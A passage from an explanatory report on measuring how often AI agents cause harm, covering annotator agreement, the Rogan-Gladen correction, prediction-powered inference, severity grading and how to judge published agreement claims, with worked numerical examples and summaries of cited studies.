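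Averages across studies can hide weak evidence. Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 84.5% for the Harvard method, but that average includes the 89% from New York, which only compares one screening with another. Their average specificity of 11.5% comes from a single study, whose screen apparently flagged 88.5% of the records without an adverse event but only 73.9% of those with one. Flagging records at random would have done better, so these figures probably reflect how that study selected or counted its records more than they reflect the criteria.

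### What carries over to agent sessions

Hospital researchers have learned to sample from a complete list of cases. *Design of a retrospective patient record study* reports that researchers in the Dutch national study drew admissions from the hospitals' information systems rather than from archived records. A company should likewise sample from its billing or usage data and then look for the matching logs, because an agent that crashes or deletes files may also leave an incomplete log.

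Agent studies also need a timing rule like the Harvard researchers'. Brennan and colleagues counted injuries discovered during the sampled hospitalisation, even if they had happened earlier, and left out those discovered during a later one. Without such a rule, they could have counted some injuries twice. A user may likewise discover in one session that an agent deleted a file the week before. The company can assign that harm to either session, as long as it applies the same rule every time.

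Blame is probably hard to judge for agents too. Annotators in the SEAM audit also agreed far more about whether a task put somebody at risk than about what a careful assistant should do. Estimates of how often agents cause losses will therefore usually be based on more reliable labels than estimates of how often they were at fault.

Causation should be easier to establish for agents. A physician has to infer from notes whether the treatment or the illness harmed a patient, and can't treat the same patient again to find out. An agent's log may show the exact command that deleted a table, and engineers can replay that command on a copy of the system and compare its state before and after. They should replay the recorded actions rather than give the agent the task again, because it might act differently the second time. Replay won't settle every case, because it can't show how a customer reacted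 to false advice, and an outside service may have changed since the session.

Agent researchers lack the long record of comparable studies that hospital researchers have. Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues drew on work from 37 countries, most of it using versions of the same two methods, so an unusual rate or kappa stands out. Studies of agents mostly use their own definitions of harm, and the agents change within months. Griffey and colleagues' 44-item checklist for reporting hospital studies could help make agent studies easier to compare. Its items include how long reviewers spent on each record and whether they counted a chain of connected harms as one event or several.

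Hospital researchers have repeated record reviews for decades, but they have learned much more about reliability than about validity. A company can safely test validity by planting harms in copies of its sessions and checking whether reviewers find them. Hospitals can't run this test because it would mean injuring patients.

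## Correcting an estimated harm rate for labelling errors

A company that knows how often its annotators make each kind of error can estimate the true harm rate from the apparent one. Epidemiologists make the same kind of adjustment with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Researchers who use language models as annotators have recently adopted it, along with a newer method called prediction-powered inference.

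### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The correction rearranges the earlier formula linking the apparent rate $p$ to the true rate $t$, which is $p = t\,Se + (1-t)(1-Sp)$. Collecting the terms in $t$ gives $p = t(Se+Sp-1) + (1-Sp)$, and solving for $t$ gives the correction:

$$t = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the invented example, the annotator who read all 10,000 sessions found an apparent rate of 2.78%, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, so the corrected rate is 0.0178 / 0.89, or 2.0%. But the company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and a small error in specificity can change the corrected rate a great deal.

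| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 99% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 98% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 97% | −0.3% |

Lowering the assumed sensitivity by ten points adds about a quarter of a point to the estimate. Lowering the assumed specificity by one point more than halves the estimate and reduces the expected annual loss from $10 million to $4.4 million.

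To estimate a specificity of 99% to within half a point, with 95% confidence, the company needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01}{0.005^2} \approx 1{,}500$$

harmless sessions with reference labels. Even then, specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, and the corrected rate from 1.4% to 2.5%. Halving that range would take about 6,000 harmless sessions.

### False alarms when harm is rare

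False positives inflate a measured harm rate proportionally more as harm becomes rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, using a language model to label a fresh sample every day. Suppose 0.1% of views are violations, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views. Among 100,000 views, it would flag 90 violations and about 100 harmless views. More than half of its detections would be false, and the measured rate would be 0.19%, nearly double the true rate.

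These figures are calculated, because Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, but the same arithmetic applies to rare harms by agents. False alarms can raise the measured rate to many times the true rate, while missed violations can lower it by at most the true rate, so Dobi and colleagues concentrate their validation on harmless items. Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within half its value would take about 15,000 harmless items.

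Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate, or when the bias approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. Leaving the rate uncorrected is sensible if false positives are very rare, because a correction based on a poorly measured false-positive rate can add more error than it removes. In the invented example, the false-positive rate of 1% is more than a third of the measured rate, so the company should correct its estimate.

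False alarms and misses can also cancel out. This happens when the true rate equals

$$t^* = \frac{1-Sp}{(1-Se)+(1-Sp)}$$

Below this rate the apparent rate is too high, and above it too low. For the invented annotator it is 9.1%.

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an automated scanner to look for vulnerabilities in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent to extend its abilities. The scanner found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 of 31,132 skills (26.1%). On 200 skills that two security researchers had labelled by hand, it caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills (82.5% sensitivity) and passed 129 of 137 harmless ones (94.2% specificity). Correcting for these error rates gives 26.5%, close to the original estimate because the missed vulnerable skills and false alarms nearly cancel out.

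The correction barely moved the rate because the rate was already close to 25%, the point at which this scanner's missed vulnerabilities and false flags cancel out. The error rates imply that the scanner missed roughly 1,440 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged about 1,340 harmless ones. The total is therefore much more trustworthy than the individual labels, since about one in six flagged skills would be harmless. If the same scanner searched for something with a true rate of 2%, it would report a rate of 7.4%.

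### Intervals for a corrected rate

An interval for a corrected rate has to allow for uncertainty in the apparent rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Dobi and colleagues give a standard approximation, the delta method, which works out how far a small error in each quantity would move the result:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat t) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) + t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{Se}) + (1-t)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{Sp})}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

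Suppose the company gets careful reference labels for a random 1,530 of its 10,000 sessions, of which 30 are harmful and 1,500 harmless. The annotator catches 27 of the 30 and wrongly flags 15 of the 1,500. The other 8,470 sessions have only the annotator's labels, which give an apparent harm rate of 2.78%. If we treat the 10,000 sessions as a sample of all the agent's work, the corrected rate is 2.0%, with a 95% interval from about 1.3% to 2.7%. The expected annual loss could therefore range from $6.4 million to $13.6 million.

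Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 59% of the variance, the apparent rate for 30% and sensitivity for 11%, even though the sensitivity estimate is based on only 30 harmful sessions. Ignoring labelling errors would give an interval from 2.4% to 3.1%, which is half as wide and excludes the true rate.

Liu and colleagues report a 95% interval from 23.1% to 30.2% and say they used the delta method. Applying the formula to their published counts gives a wider interval, from about 21.5% to 31.4%.

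The formula also fails when an annotator makes no errors of one kind in the reference sample. If there are no false alarms among 300 harmless sessions, it treats a specificity of 100% as certain, although by the rule of three the false-positive rate could be as high as 1%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026), a study of how prompts affect a model's answers, avoids this with a Bayesian calculation that keeps some probability on error rates above zero. Analysts can also bootstrap the whole calculation, resampling the reference sessions and the other sessions separately and correcting the rate each time, but the resamples won't contain any false alarms if the reference sample has none.

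### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023, which combines many quick labels with a few careful ones and doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

1. Have the cheap annotator, often a language model, label every session.
2. Have careful reviewers label a random sample of the same sessions.
3. Within the sample, subtract the careful reviewers' harm rate from the cheap annotator's.
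4. Subtract this difference from the cheap annotator's rate on the remaining sessions.

In the example, the cheap annotator flagged 42 of the 1,530 sampled sessions and the careful reviewers found 30 harmful. The difference of 12 sessions is 0.78 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 2.78% − 0.78%, or 2.0%.

A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the cheap labels a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat t = \bar y_{\text{careful}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

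Here $\bar y_{\text{careful}}$ is the careful reviewers' rate, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the cheap annotator's rates on the remaining sessions and on the sample. A weight of 0 ignores the cheap labels, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the cheap labels are biased. The best weight in the example is about 0.55.

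The next table compares several ways to use 1,530 careful readings.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Careful labels alone | ±0.70 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.72 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±0.65 |
| PPI++ | ±0.50 |
| Careful reading of all 278 flagged sessions and a random 1,252 unflagged ones | ±0.36 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does slightly worse than ignoring the 8,470 cheap labels and using only the 1,530 careful ones. PPI++ uses both sets, and its estimate is as precise as one from about 3,000 careful labels alone. Its gain depends on the squared correlation between the cheap labels and the truth, which is 0.57 here. This equals the kappa expected between two annotators who have these error rates and make their errors independently. Even with unlimited cheap labels, the PPI++ estimate would be only as precise as one from about 3,600 careful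 labels.

The last row uses the two-stage design with a sample of unflagged sessions. It is the most precise because the reviewers read every flagged session, and harms are common in that group. Its true interval would be lopsided, since the unflagged sample would contain only two or three missed harms on average. Pinterest also samples risky items more heavily and weights the results. The heavier sampling made violations 6 to 11 times as common in its samples.

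In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in large samples, basic prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that PPI++ with the best weight does as well as any method can with the same yes-or-no labels. They also compared the methods on real data in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. They had two language models judge the same answers, then used people's choices for a random 10% to correct the estimate from the rest.

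Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the 90% intervals from PPI++ had an average width of 0.27 to 0.30 and contained the true share about 90% of the time. Rogan-Gladen intervals had an average width of 0.76 to 0.96, on a scale from 0 to 1. In several comparisons, intervals from the uncorrected labels never contained the true share.

The gap was so large because the judges were poor. Their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, compared with 1.89 for the invented annotator. The true shares were also close to one half, and Chen and colleagues simulated no rate below 10%, so their results are weak evidence of how the intervals perform for rare harms. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), whose method uses a model's predictions to choose which items to label, reports that its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have on a dataset of rare events.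 A company with few harmful sessions in its careful sample should therefore not rely on the usual intervals for either method.

Prediction-powered inference can do worse than careful labels alone when the predicted labels are poor. In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), with 200 careful labels and 2,000 items, the average interval width was 1.15 using careful labels alone, 0.45 with the best possible predictions and 1.22 with a poor set. Fitting the predictions to the same 200 labels without adjustment produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value only 87% of the time. This is another reason not to correct a screen's results with sessions that helped to improve it.

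The Rogan-Gladen correction remains accurate if the harm rate changes while the annotator's error rates stay the same. Suppose the true rate falls to 1%, so that the apparent rate becomes 1.89%. The old sensitivity and specificity still give the correct rate, 1%, but subtracting the old difference of 0.78 points gives 1.11%. The correction can also use reference sessions enriched with harms, which can't be used to estimate the harm rate directly unless the company knows how to weight them.

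### When the correction fails

The formula gives a negative result whenever the apparent rate is below the assumed false-positive rate. If a screen flags nothing, like the ordering-agent gate that Zhang and colleagues tested, the formula returns zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, recommends replacing negative results with zero, and analysts often do. A reader who sees only the zero could mistake it for evidence of safety, when it may only mean that the estimated specificity was too low.

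The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If they add up to 1.05, the formula divides by 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the apparent rate becomes an error of twenty points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when an analyst also uses error rates measured on another model's answers. Language models judged the answers that Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 gave to exam questions with known solutions. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. For one judge, sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on Gemma's answers and 1.38 on Qwen's.

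| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting both models with the same set of error rates gave a much worse estimate than no correction, with an interval that strongly supported the wrong direction. PPI++ gave the correct direction, but its estimate was three times too large and its interval did not contain the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting the sum of sensitivity and specificity for each model, with an interval, and making weaker claims when that sum is low or differs between models.

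An agent update could cause the same problem for a company. Suppose the new agent does harm just as often, but its harms are less obvious and the annotator catches only 60% of them. The apparent rate falls to 2.18%. Correcting it with the old sensitivity of 90% gives 1.3%, so the company would wrongly report that harm had fallen by a third.

Labelling error rates can differ even between instructions given to the same models. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and used an automatic scorer to flag unsupported claims in their answers. Two language models that rated a subset of the answers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.958. But measured against one of them, the scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting. With only 48 answers for each way of prompting, some of this spread could be chance.

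Small samples also limited the correction. The scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 11.3 percentage points higher under a prompt that insisted the subject existed than under a neutral one. Correcting each prompt's rate separately reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Direct ratings of all the answers gave a difference of 7.0 points. Selecting difficult cases for a reference sample would not have helped, because the share of the scorer's flags that were correct depended on the sample. For prompts that appealed to authority, it was 63% in a sample enriched with difficult answers and 97% in a balanced one.

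If annotators miss severe harms more often than minor ones, the expected loss can be wrong even when the corrected harm rate is right. In the earlier mix, 160 harms cost $250 each and 40 cost $1,500 each. If the annotator catches 156 of the minor harms and 24 of the severe ones, sensitivity is still 90% and the corrected rate is still 2%. But the harms caught cost an average of $417, compared with $500 for all 200. Multiplying the correct rate by the lower average gives an expected annual loss of $8.3 million instead of $10 million.

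To avoid this, a company can estimate error rates separately for each grade of severity, or apply prediction-powered inference to the cost of the harm in each session instead of a yes-or-no label. Both approaches need enough severe harms in the carefully labelled sample, and a random sample of 1,530 sessions would contain only about six.

### Errors in the reference labels

With reference labels from a random sample, both methods estimate the rate that the reference reviewers would find if they read every session. If the true rate is 2% and those reviewers catch 80% of harms with no false alarms, the corrected rate approaches 1.6% as the sample grows. If they instead catch every harm but wrongly flag 1% of harmless sessions, it approaches about 3%.

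Reference reviewers do make such errors. When Dobi and colleagues tested trained reviewers against labels settled by experts, taking the majority of three reviews instead of one review reduced the false-positive rate by 1.9 percentage points for one policy and 1.3 for another. A single reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the harmless test items for the first policy. The test items may have been harder than ordinary content, but reference labels with that many false positives would be useless for correcting a rate of 0.1%.

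The choice of annotator can change the estimated rate more than the correction itself does. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, used a language model to identify educational posts. The model labelled 23.3% of posts as educational, and correcting that rate with the final reference labels gave 19.5%. Using the first annotator's labels as the reference instead gave 12.7%, and using the second's gave 24.0%.

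Agreement among the people who make the reference labels therefore still matters. Suppose two careful reviewers each mark 30 of the 1,530 sampled sessions harmful, but both mark only 22 of the same sessions, which gives a kappa of 0.73. The reference rate is 1.4% if it counts only sessions that both marked, and 2.5% if it counts sessions that either marked. The usual interval for a corrected rate doesn't include this uncertainty, so the company should also report the corrected rate under each reviewer's labels.

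In the agent-skills study, the two researchers who made the reference labels had a kappa of 0.83 before discussing their disagreements. Four of the scanner's eight false alarms were security tools that openly access passwords or other sensitive data as part of their normal function. Liu and colleagues counted these four as harmless. Counting them as vulnerable would raise the corrected rate from 26.5% to 28.7%, a much larger change than the correction made.

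High agreement doesn't rule out errors that the reference reviewers share with the annotator. In the earlier example where half of the 200 harms left no sign in the record, reference reviewers who read the same record would measure the annotator's sensitivity and specificity as 100%. The correction would leave the rate at 1%, and a larger reference sample would only narrow the interval around it.

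## Deciding whether the labels are good enough for a risk estimate

Researchers can decide whether labels are good enough in two ways. They can set a minimum level of agreement in advance and reject labels that fall short. Or they can work out how large an error would be acceptable for the estimate's intended use, then check whether the labels are accurate enough to keep the error within that limit.

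### Fixed cut-offs

Hayes and Krippendorff say in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that researchers can trust conclusions from coded data only after showing that the data are reliable. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of its text-analysis software, repeats Krippendorff's cut-off, a minimum alpha of 0.667. It also repeats his advice to test the result statistically, so that labels don't pass because of a lucky sample.

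Cut-offs are simple, and researchers who announce one can't easily lower it after seeing the results. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), a study of how people reason about difficult decisions, required 95% agreement on its four main fields. Three fell short, and the researchers reported those three along with their reliability, so readers can see which results depend on weaker labels.

Even with a fixed cut-off, researchers can influence whether labels pass if they choose the coefficient after seeing the ratings. For *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated how ready seven methods of governing AI were for use. They agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, so the ratings would pass a minimum of 0.667 only with quadratic weights. One more agreement would have raised the quadratic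 figure to 0.87.

Some researchers set a higher cut-off when the stakes are higher. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory tests of agents, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 for scores used to decide deployment or legal compliance. This is better than a single cut-off, but an insurer still can't use it to work out how wrong a harm rate could be.

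If harm is rare and the annotators' errors are independent, the bounds derived earlier from kappa imply that the apparent rate is at most about $1/\kappa$ times the true rate. The apparent rate can therefore be up to a quarter too high at a kappa of 0.80, and up to a half too high at 0.67. This is a better reason than convention for requiring 0.80, but it doesn't hold if the annotators share errors.

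*The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for education researchers, favours strict cut-offs for agreement where mistakes could cause substantial harm, but suggests that lower ones may be acceptable in large datasets because errors average out. Accepting lower cut-offs for that reason is poor advice for rare harms, because false alarms inflate the estimated rate however many sessions the company collects.

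### Working backwards from the decision

Suppose an insurer can tolerate an estimate that overstates the true rate of 2% by at most a quarter. The apparent rate can then be no higher than 2.5%, which would put the expected annual loss at $12.5 million instead of $10 million. If the annotators catch every harm, the harmful sessions account for 2 percentage points, so false alarms can add only 0.5. Since 98% of sessions are harmless, the false-positive rate must satisfy

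$$0.98 \times (1-Sp) \le 0.005, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1-Sp \le 0.51\%$$

That is about 50 false alarms among the 9,800 harmless sessions. If the annotators caught only 90% of harms, the limit would rise to 0.71%, but the insurer would then be relying on missed harms to offset false alarms.

A high kappa can't replace this requirement. Suppose a mistake in the codebook leads two annotators to flag the same 98 harmless sessions, and they make no other errors. Their kappa is 1, but the apparent rate is 2.98%, almost 50% above the true rate of 2%. If two other annotators each miss 25% of harms and wrongly flag 0.51% of harmless sessions, independently of each other, their kappa is only about 0.55, but each would report a rate of about 2%. Requiring a kappa of at least 0.80 would therefore mean accepting the first pair's inflated estimate and rejecting the second pair's, which is about right.

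To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence, the company needs about 600 harmless sessions with reference labels and no false alarms among them. If the annotators raise one false alarm, it needs about 950 sessions, and if they raise two, about 1,260. It should therefore choose the size of the reference sample based on the false-positive rate it can tolerate.

Other decisions require much less accuracy. The labels from annotators with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity gave an apparent rate of 2.78% and a kappa of 0.57. If the annotators' errors are independent, the true rate is between about 1.6% and 4.7%. That range is narrow enough for a company to keep an agent it would withdraw only if the rate exceeded 5%, or to decide against releasing one it would release only if the rate were below 1%. It is too wide to determine whether the rate is above 2%.

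Some uses of the labels don't require a rate. Thomas and colleagues point out that even when kappa is low, the items on which annotators agree can be good examples for training. A company could likewise show its staff the sessions that both annotators marked harmful.

The standard should also apply to the quantity the analysis uses. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which compares ways of scoring language models' answers, alpha was 0.571 for a single annotator's grade. That fails Krippendorff's test, but the analysis averaged grades over a panel of annotators, and these averages had a reliability of 0.802.

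The main weakness of a decision-based standard is that researchers can choose a generous tolerance after seeing the results. They should write the tolerance down before labelling starts, as they would a cut-off. A minimum kappa is still a useful early check, because low agreement on an adequate sample usually means that the codebook or the evidence needs work. Labels that pass this check also need to be tested for accuracy.

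### Errors on the most costly harms

Suppose reviewers grade 200 harms, of which 190 are minor and cost $100 each and 10 are severe and cost $100,000 each, for a total loss of $1,019,000. The reviewers grade every minor harm correctly but call three of the severe harms minor. Their grades are correct for 197 of the 200 harms, or 98.5%, and kappa between their grades and the true ones is about 0.82. But the loss calculated from their grades is $719,300, which is 29% too low.

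If they had instead called three minor harms severe, the calculated loss would have been 29% too high and kappa would have been 0.86.

Each severe harm accounts for nearly 10% of the total, so an insurer who can tolerate a 25% error can accept at most two severe harms graded as minor. A company can check for these mistakes by giving a second review to every harm that could plausibly have been expensive. This will improve the estimate more than raising agreement on the 190 cheap harms.

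Even if every grade were correct, the average loss would still be uncertain. If one batch contains ten severe harms, the long-run average could be from about 5 to 18 per batch, which would put the average loss per batch between about $0.5 million and $1.9 million. Past costs may also be a poor guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and contrast the invented refund policies of 2022 with the wrongful-death cases of 2025.

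### Severity labels set by fixed rules

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a way to price insurance from records of agents' sessions. They use fixed rules instead of annotators to label severity:

1. Code sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing or deleting.
2. Rules score the action for how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect and how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent, among other things. Reading a file scores 0 for irreversibility, and permanently deleting one scores 1.
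3. A formula converts the scores for the whole session into a probability of loss.
4. Further rules combine this probability with the value of the customer's assets, the likely severity and the terms of the policy to give an expected claim.

In one example, an agent repairs code that reads dates and then runs an update on a live database. Only two of its ten actions change anything, and the database update accounts for nearly all the risk. The formula gives a 22.1% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

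The rules always give the same label to the same session, so their reliability is perfect, but this is no evidence that $29,200 is the right amount. Xu and colleagues had no settled claims, so they based their scale of losses on 31 public cases and their own scenarios.

The main check was an audit of 300 sessions. An expert reviewed labels that were already filled in and left 295 unchanged. This is weaker evidence than independent labelling. The reviewed risk category matched the rules in 92.7% of cases. The expert fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest.

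Xu and colleagues also used 10,037 recorded security incidents to check whether their categories covered the main kinds of loss. They repeated their comparison of pricing and control policies 500 times with altered severities, costs and classifications of actions. They acknowledge that the audit supports the validity of the labels "but not magnitude". They therefore present their results as evidence about which policies work better, not as final insurance rates. This limit is reasonable because if every dollar amount were twice what it should be, the expert might still accept the same labels, but the premiums would be far too high.

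### Shares that are not risks

Even if every harm label is correct, the labels may not give a risk estimate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events, such as accidents, attacks and demonstrations of security flaws. In 336 of them, a generative AI system acted as an agent, and 81 of those 336 (24%) caused real harm to somebody. The next table, which covers all 487 records, shows why 24% is not the chance that an agent will cause harm.

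| How the event became public | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported to the developer or public | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The overall share of records that involve real harm depends mainly on how many flaws and demonstrations researchers publish. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Leaving them out raises the share from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Another 300 harmless demonstrations would lower the share from 24% to 13% without any change in how agents behave.

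A second reviewer checked every record with the existing labels in view, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic. Instead, they calculate how much doubtful labels could change the harm rate. Among all 380 records in which an agent acted, including physical systems such as robots, 33% involved real harm. Reassigning every record where the agent's role was debatable gives a range from 27% to 42%. That range is more useful to a reader than a kappa would be, although it applies to the registry and not to agents in use.

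*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a study of tool-using models in several languages, gives a similar warning. Its samples were not random, so they can be used to measure agreement between labels but not how common harm is. A second language model marked fewer responses as harmful than the first in every language, so the harm rate depended on which model did the labelling.

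To estimate a risk, researchers also need to know how much people used the system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates harm and exposure separately. US regulators recorded 537 incidents involving self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9 to 5.

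Where no official count exists, they use a language model to find matching reports in an incident database. To check the model, they sampled reports it had labelled as full matches, partial matches or non-matches, and had people label a shuffled selection without seeing the model's labels. The table shows the average kappa for whether a report fully matched the question.

| Topic | People | Between people | Between model and people |
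|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or damage from self-driving vehicles | 3 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | 4 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people better than people agreed with each other, but not on every part of the question. For self-driving vehicles, its average kappa on whether the right kind of harm had occurred was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check because each topic had only a few pairs to compare. They also don't rely on one perfect kappa between the model and a person, because the person may have seen the model's labels. They say a stronger test would need at least five people per topic, a second model and a repeated run.

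The kappas also don't measure agreement on the amount of harm in each report. For chatbots and self-harm, the model found 12 full matches in 2025 and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these conversations came from two general reports about chatbots, so even with perfect agreement on the 12 matches, the upper estimate would still be more than ten times the lower one. Mengesha and colleagues' main estimate of 4 million harmful conversations comes from usage data and several assumptions, so it depends little on these labels.

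### Reporting a range

If annotators disagree about which sessions are harmful, the company can report the harm rate under several rules for combining their labels. Suppose three annotators read all 10,000 sessions, each with 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity and independent errors.

| Rule | Sessions counted as harmful | Rate | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three say harmful | 146 | 1.5% | $7.3 million |
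| At least two say harmful | 197 | 2.0% | $9.9 million |
| Any one says harmful | 491 | 4.9% | $24.5 million |

If the insurer would make the same decision at both ends of the range, the disagreement doesn't matter. If not, the company has to resolve the disputed sessions.

The range is not a confidence interval. With five such annotators, it would widen to 1.2–6.8%, although the majority vote would still give a rate of about 2.0%, so the company should say how many annotators it used. The range also won't contain the true rate if the annotators all miss too many of the same harms.

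Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, provide a real example of such a range. They tested whether chatbots give harmful answers about disability, and had two annotators label each of 525 responses. The average kappa was 0.31, and the annotators disagreed on 143 responses. Another reviewer judged 57 of those harmful, which made the overall rate of harmful responses 23.6%. The published figures imply that both annotators marked 67 responses harmful, so the rate would be 12.8% if both had to agree and 40.0% if one annotator's label were enough.

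The paper also gives a rate of 17.5% for the responses on which the annotators agreed. This rate is less useful because it leaves out more than a quarter of the data, the responses that are hardest to judge. The 23.6% rate has a different weakness, which is that one person decided 57 of its 124 harmful labels.

The rule for combining labels can matter even more. In *MetaHarm* (2025), a collection of 19,422 YouTube videos, 26.3% counted as harmful if experts, crowdworkers and a language model all had to agree, but 72.2% did under a looser rule.

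### What to do when the labels fail

The easiest remedy is to narrow the claim. In DisaBench, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest harm rate, followed by Grok-3 and Phi-4, both before and after the further review. The labels therefore support that ranking better than any one rate. The ranking could still be wrong if annotators made more mistakes on one model's responses, although they didn't know which model had written each one. A company whose labels can't support a rate can also report the harms it has confirmed with direct evidence as a minimum.

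If annotators see the same facts but apply different rules, the codebook needs revision. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reviews all 91 conversations on which the human majority and the language-model majority disagreed about the user's intent. People often chose a single category, such as financial harm, when the instructions required a separate judgment on each category. A clearer instruction could fix that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding borderline cases and counterexamples to the codebook, especially cases on which experts first disagreed.

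After the company revises the definition, it has to relabel every session it uses in the estimate, since the old labels follow the old definition. It also has to measure agreement again on new sessions.

Revising the codebook won't help if the record lacks the necessary facts. An annotator can't grade the harm from a deleted table without knowing whether a backup existed. In that case the company needs better evidence, such as the state of the database, the customer's account or the bill for repairs. If the sample contains too few harms, it needs more harmful sessions.

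### What to look for in a published agreement claim

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share across the field may be lower. He also judged that about 80% of the papers misused, incompletely reported or omitted such measures, but he reports that estimates from four coders (himself and three language models) ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

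Some of the errors he lists concern the choice of coefficient, but it usually matters more whether the paper gives enough information to judge the labels. A reader should look for:

1. **The annotators.** There should be at least two, working independently. In four of Caban's papers, the "agreement" was between repeated runs of one model. Thomas and colleagues also want researchers to describe the annotators' expertise.
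2. **The stage.** The coefficient should come from labels recorded before any discussion, and the paper should explain how the annotators settled disagreements.
3. **The sample.** A kappa from flagged, enriched or easy sessions doesn't apply to ordinary ones.
4. **The counts.** The most important is how many sessions both annotators marked harmful. If neither marked any, kappa is undefined, not perfect.
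5. **The interval.** A description such as "substantial" doesn't replace it. One paper in Caban's survey called an alpha of 0.585 "decent", although it is below both of Krippendorff's limits.
6. **The error rates.** The paper should compare the labels with better evidence, separately for harmful and harmless sessions.
7. **The severity grades.** Agreement that a harm occurred doesn't show agreement about its cost.
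8. **The denominator.** The paper should say which sessions or uses the rate covers, and how the researchers selected them.
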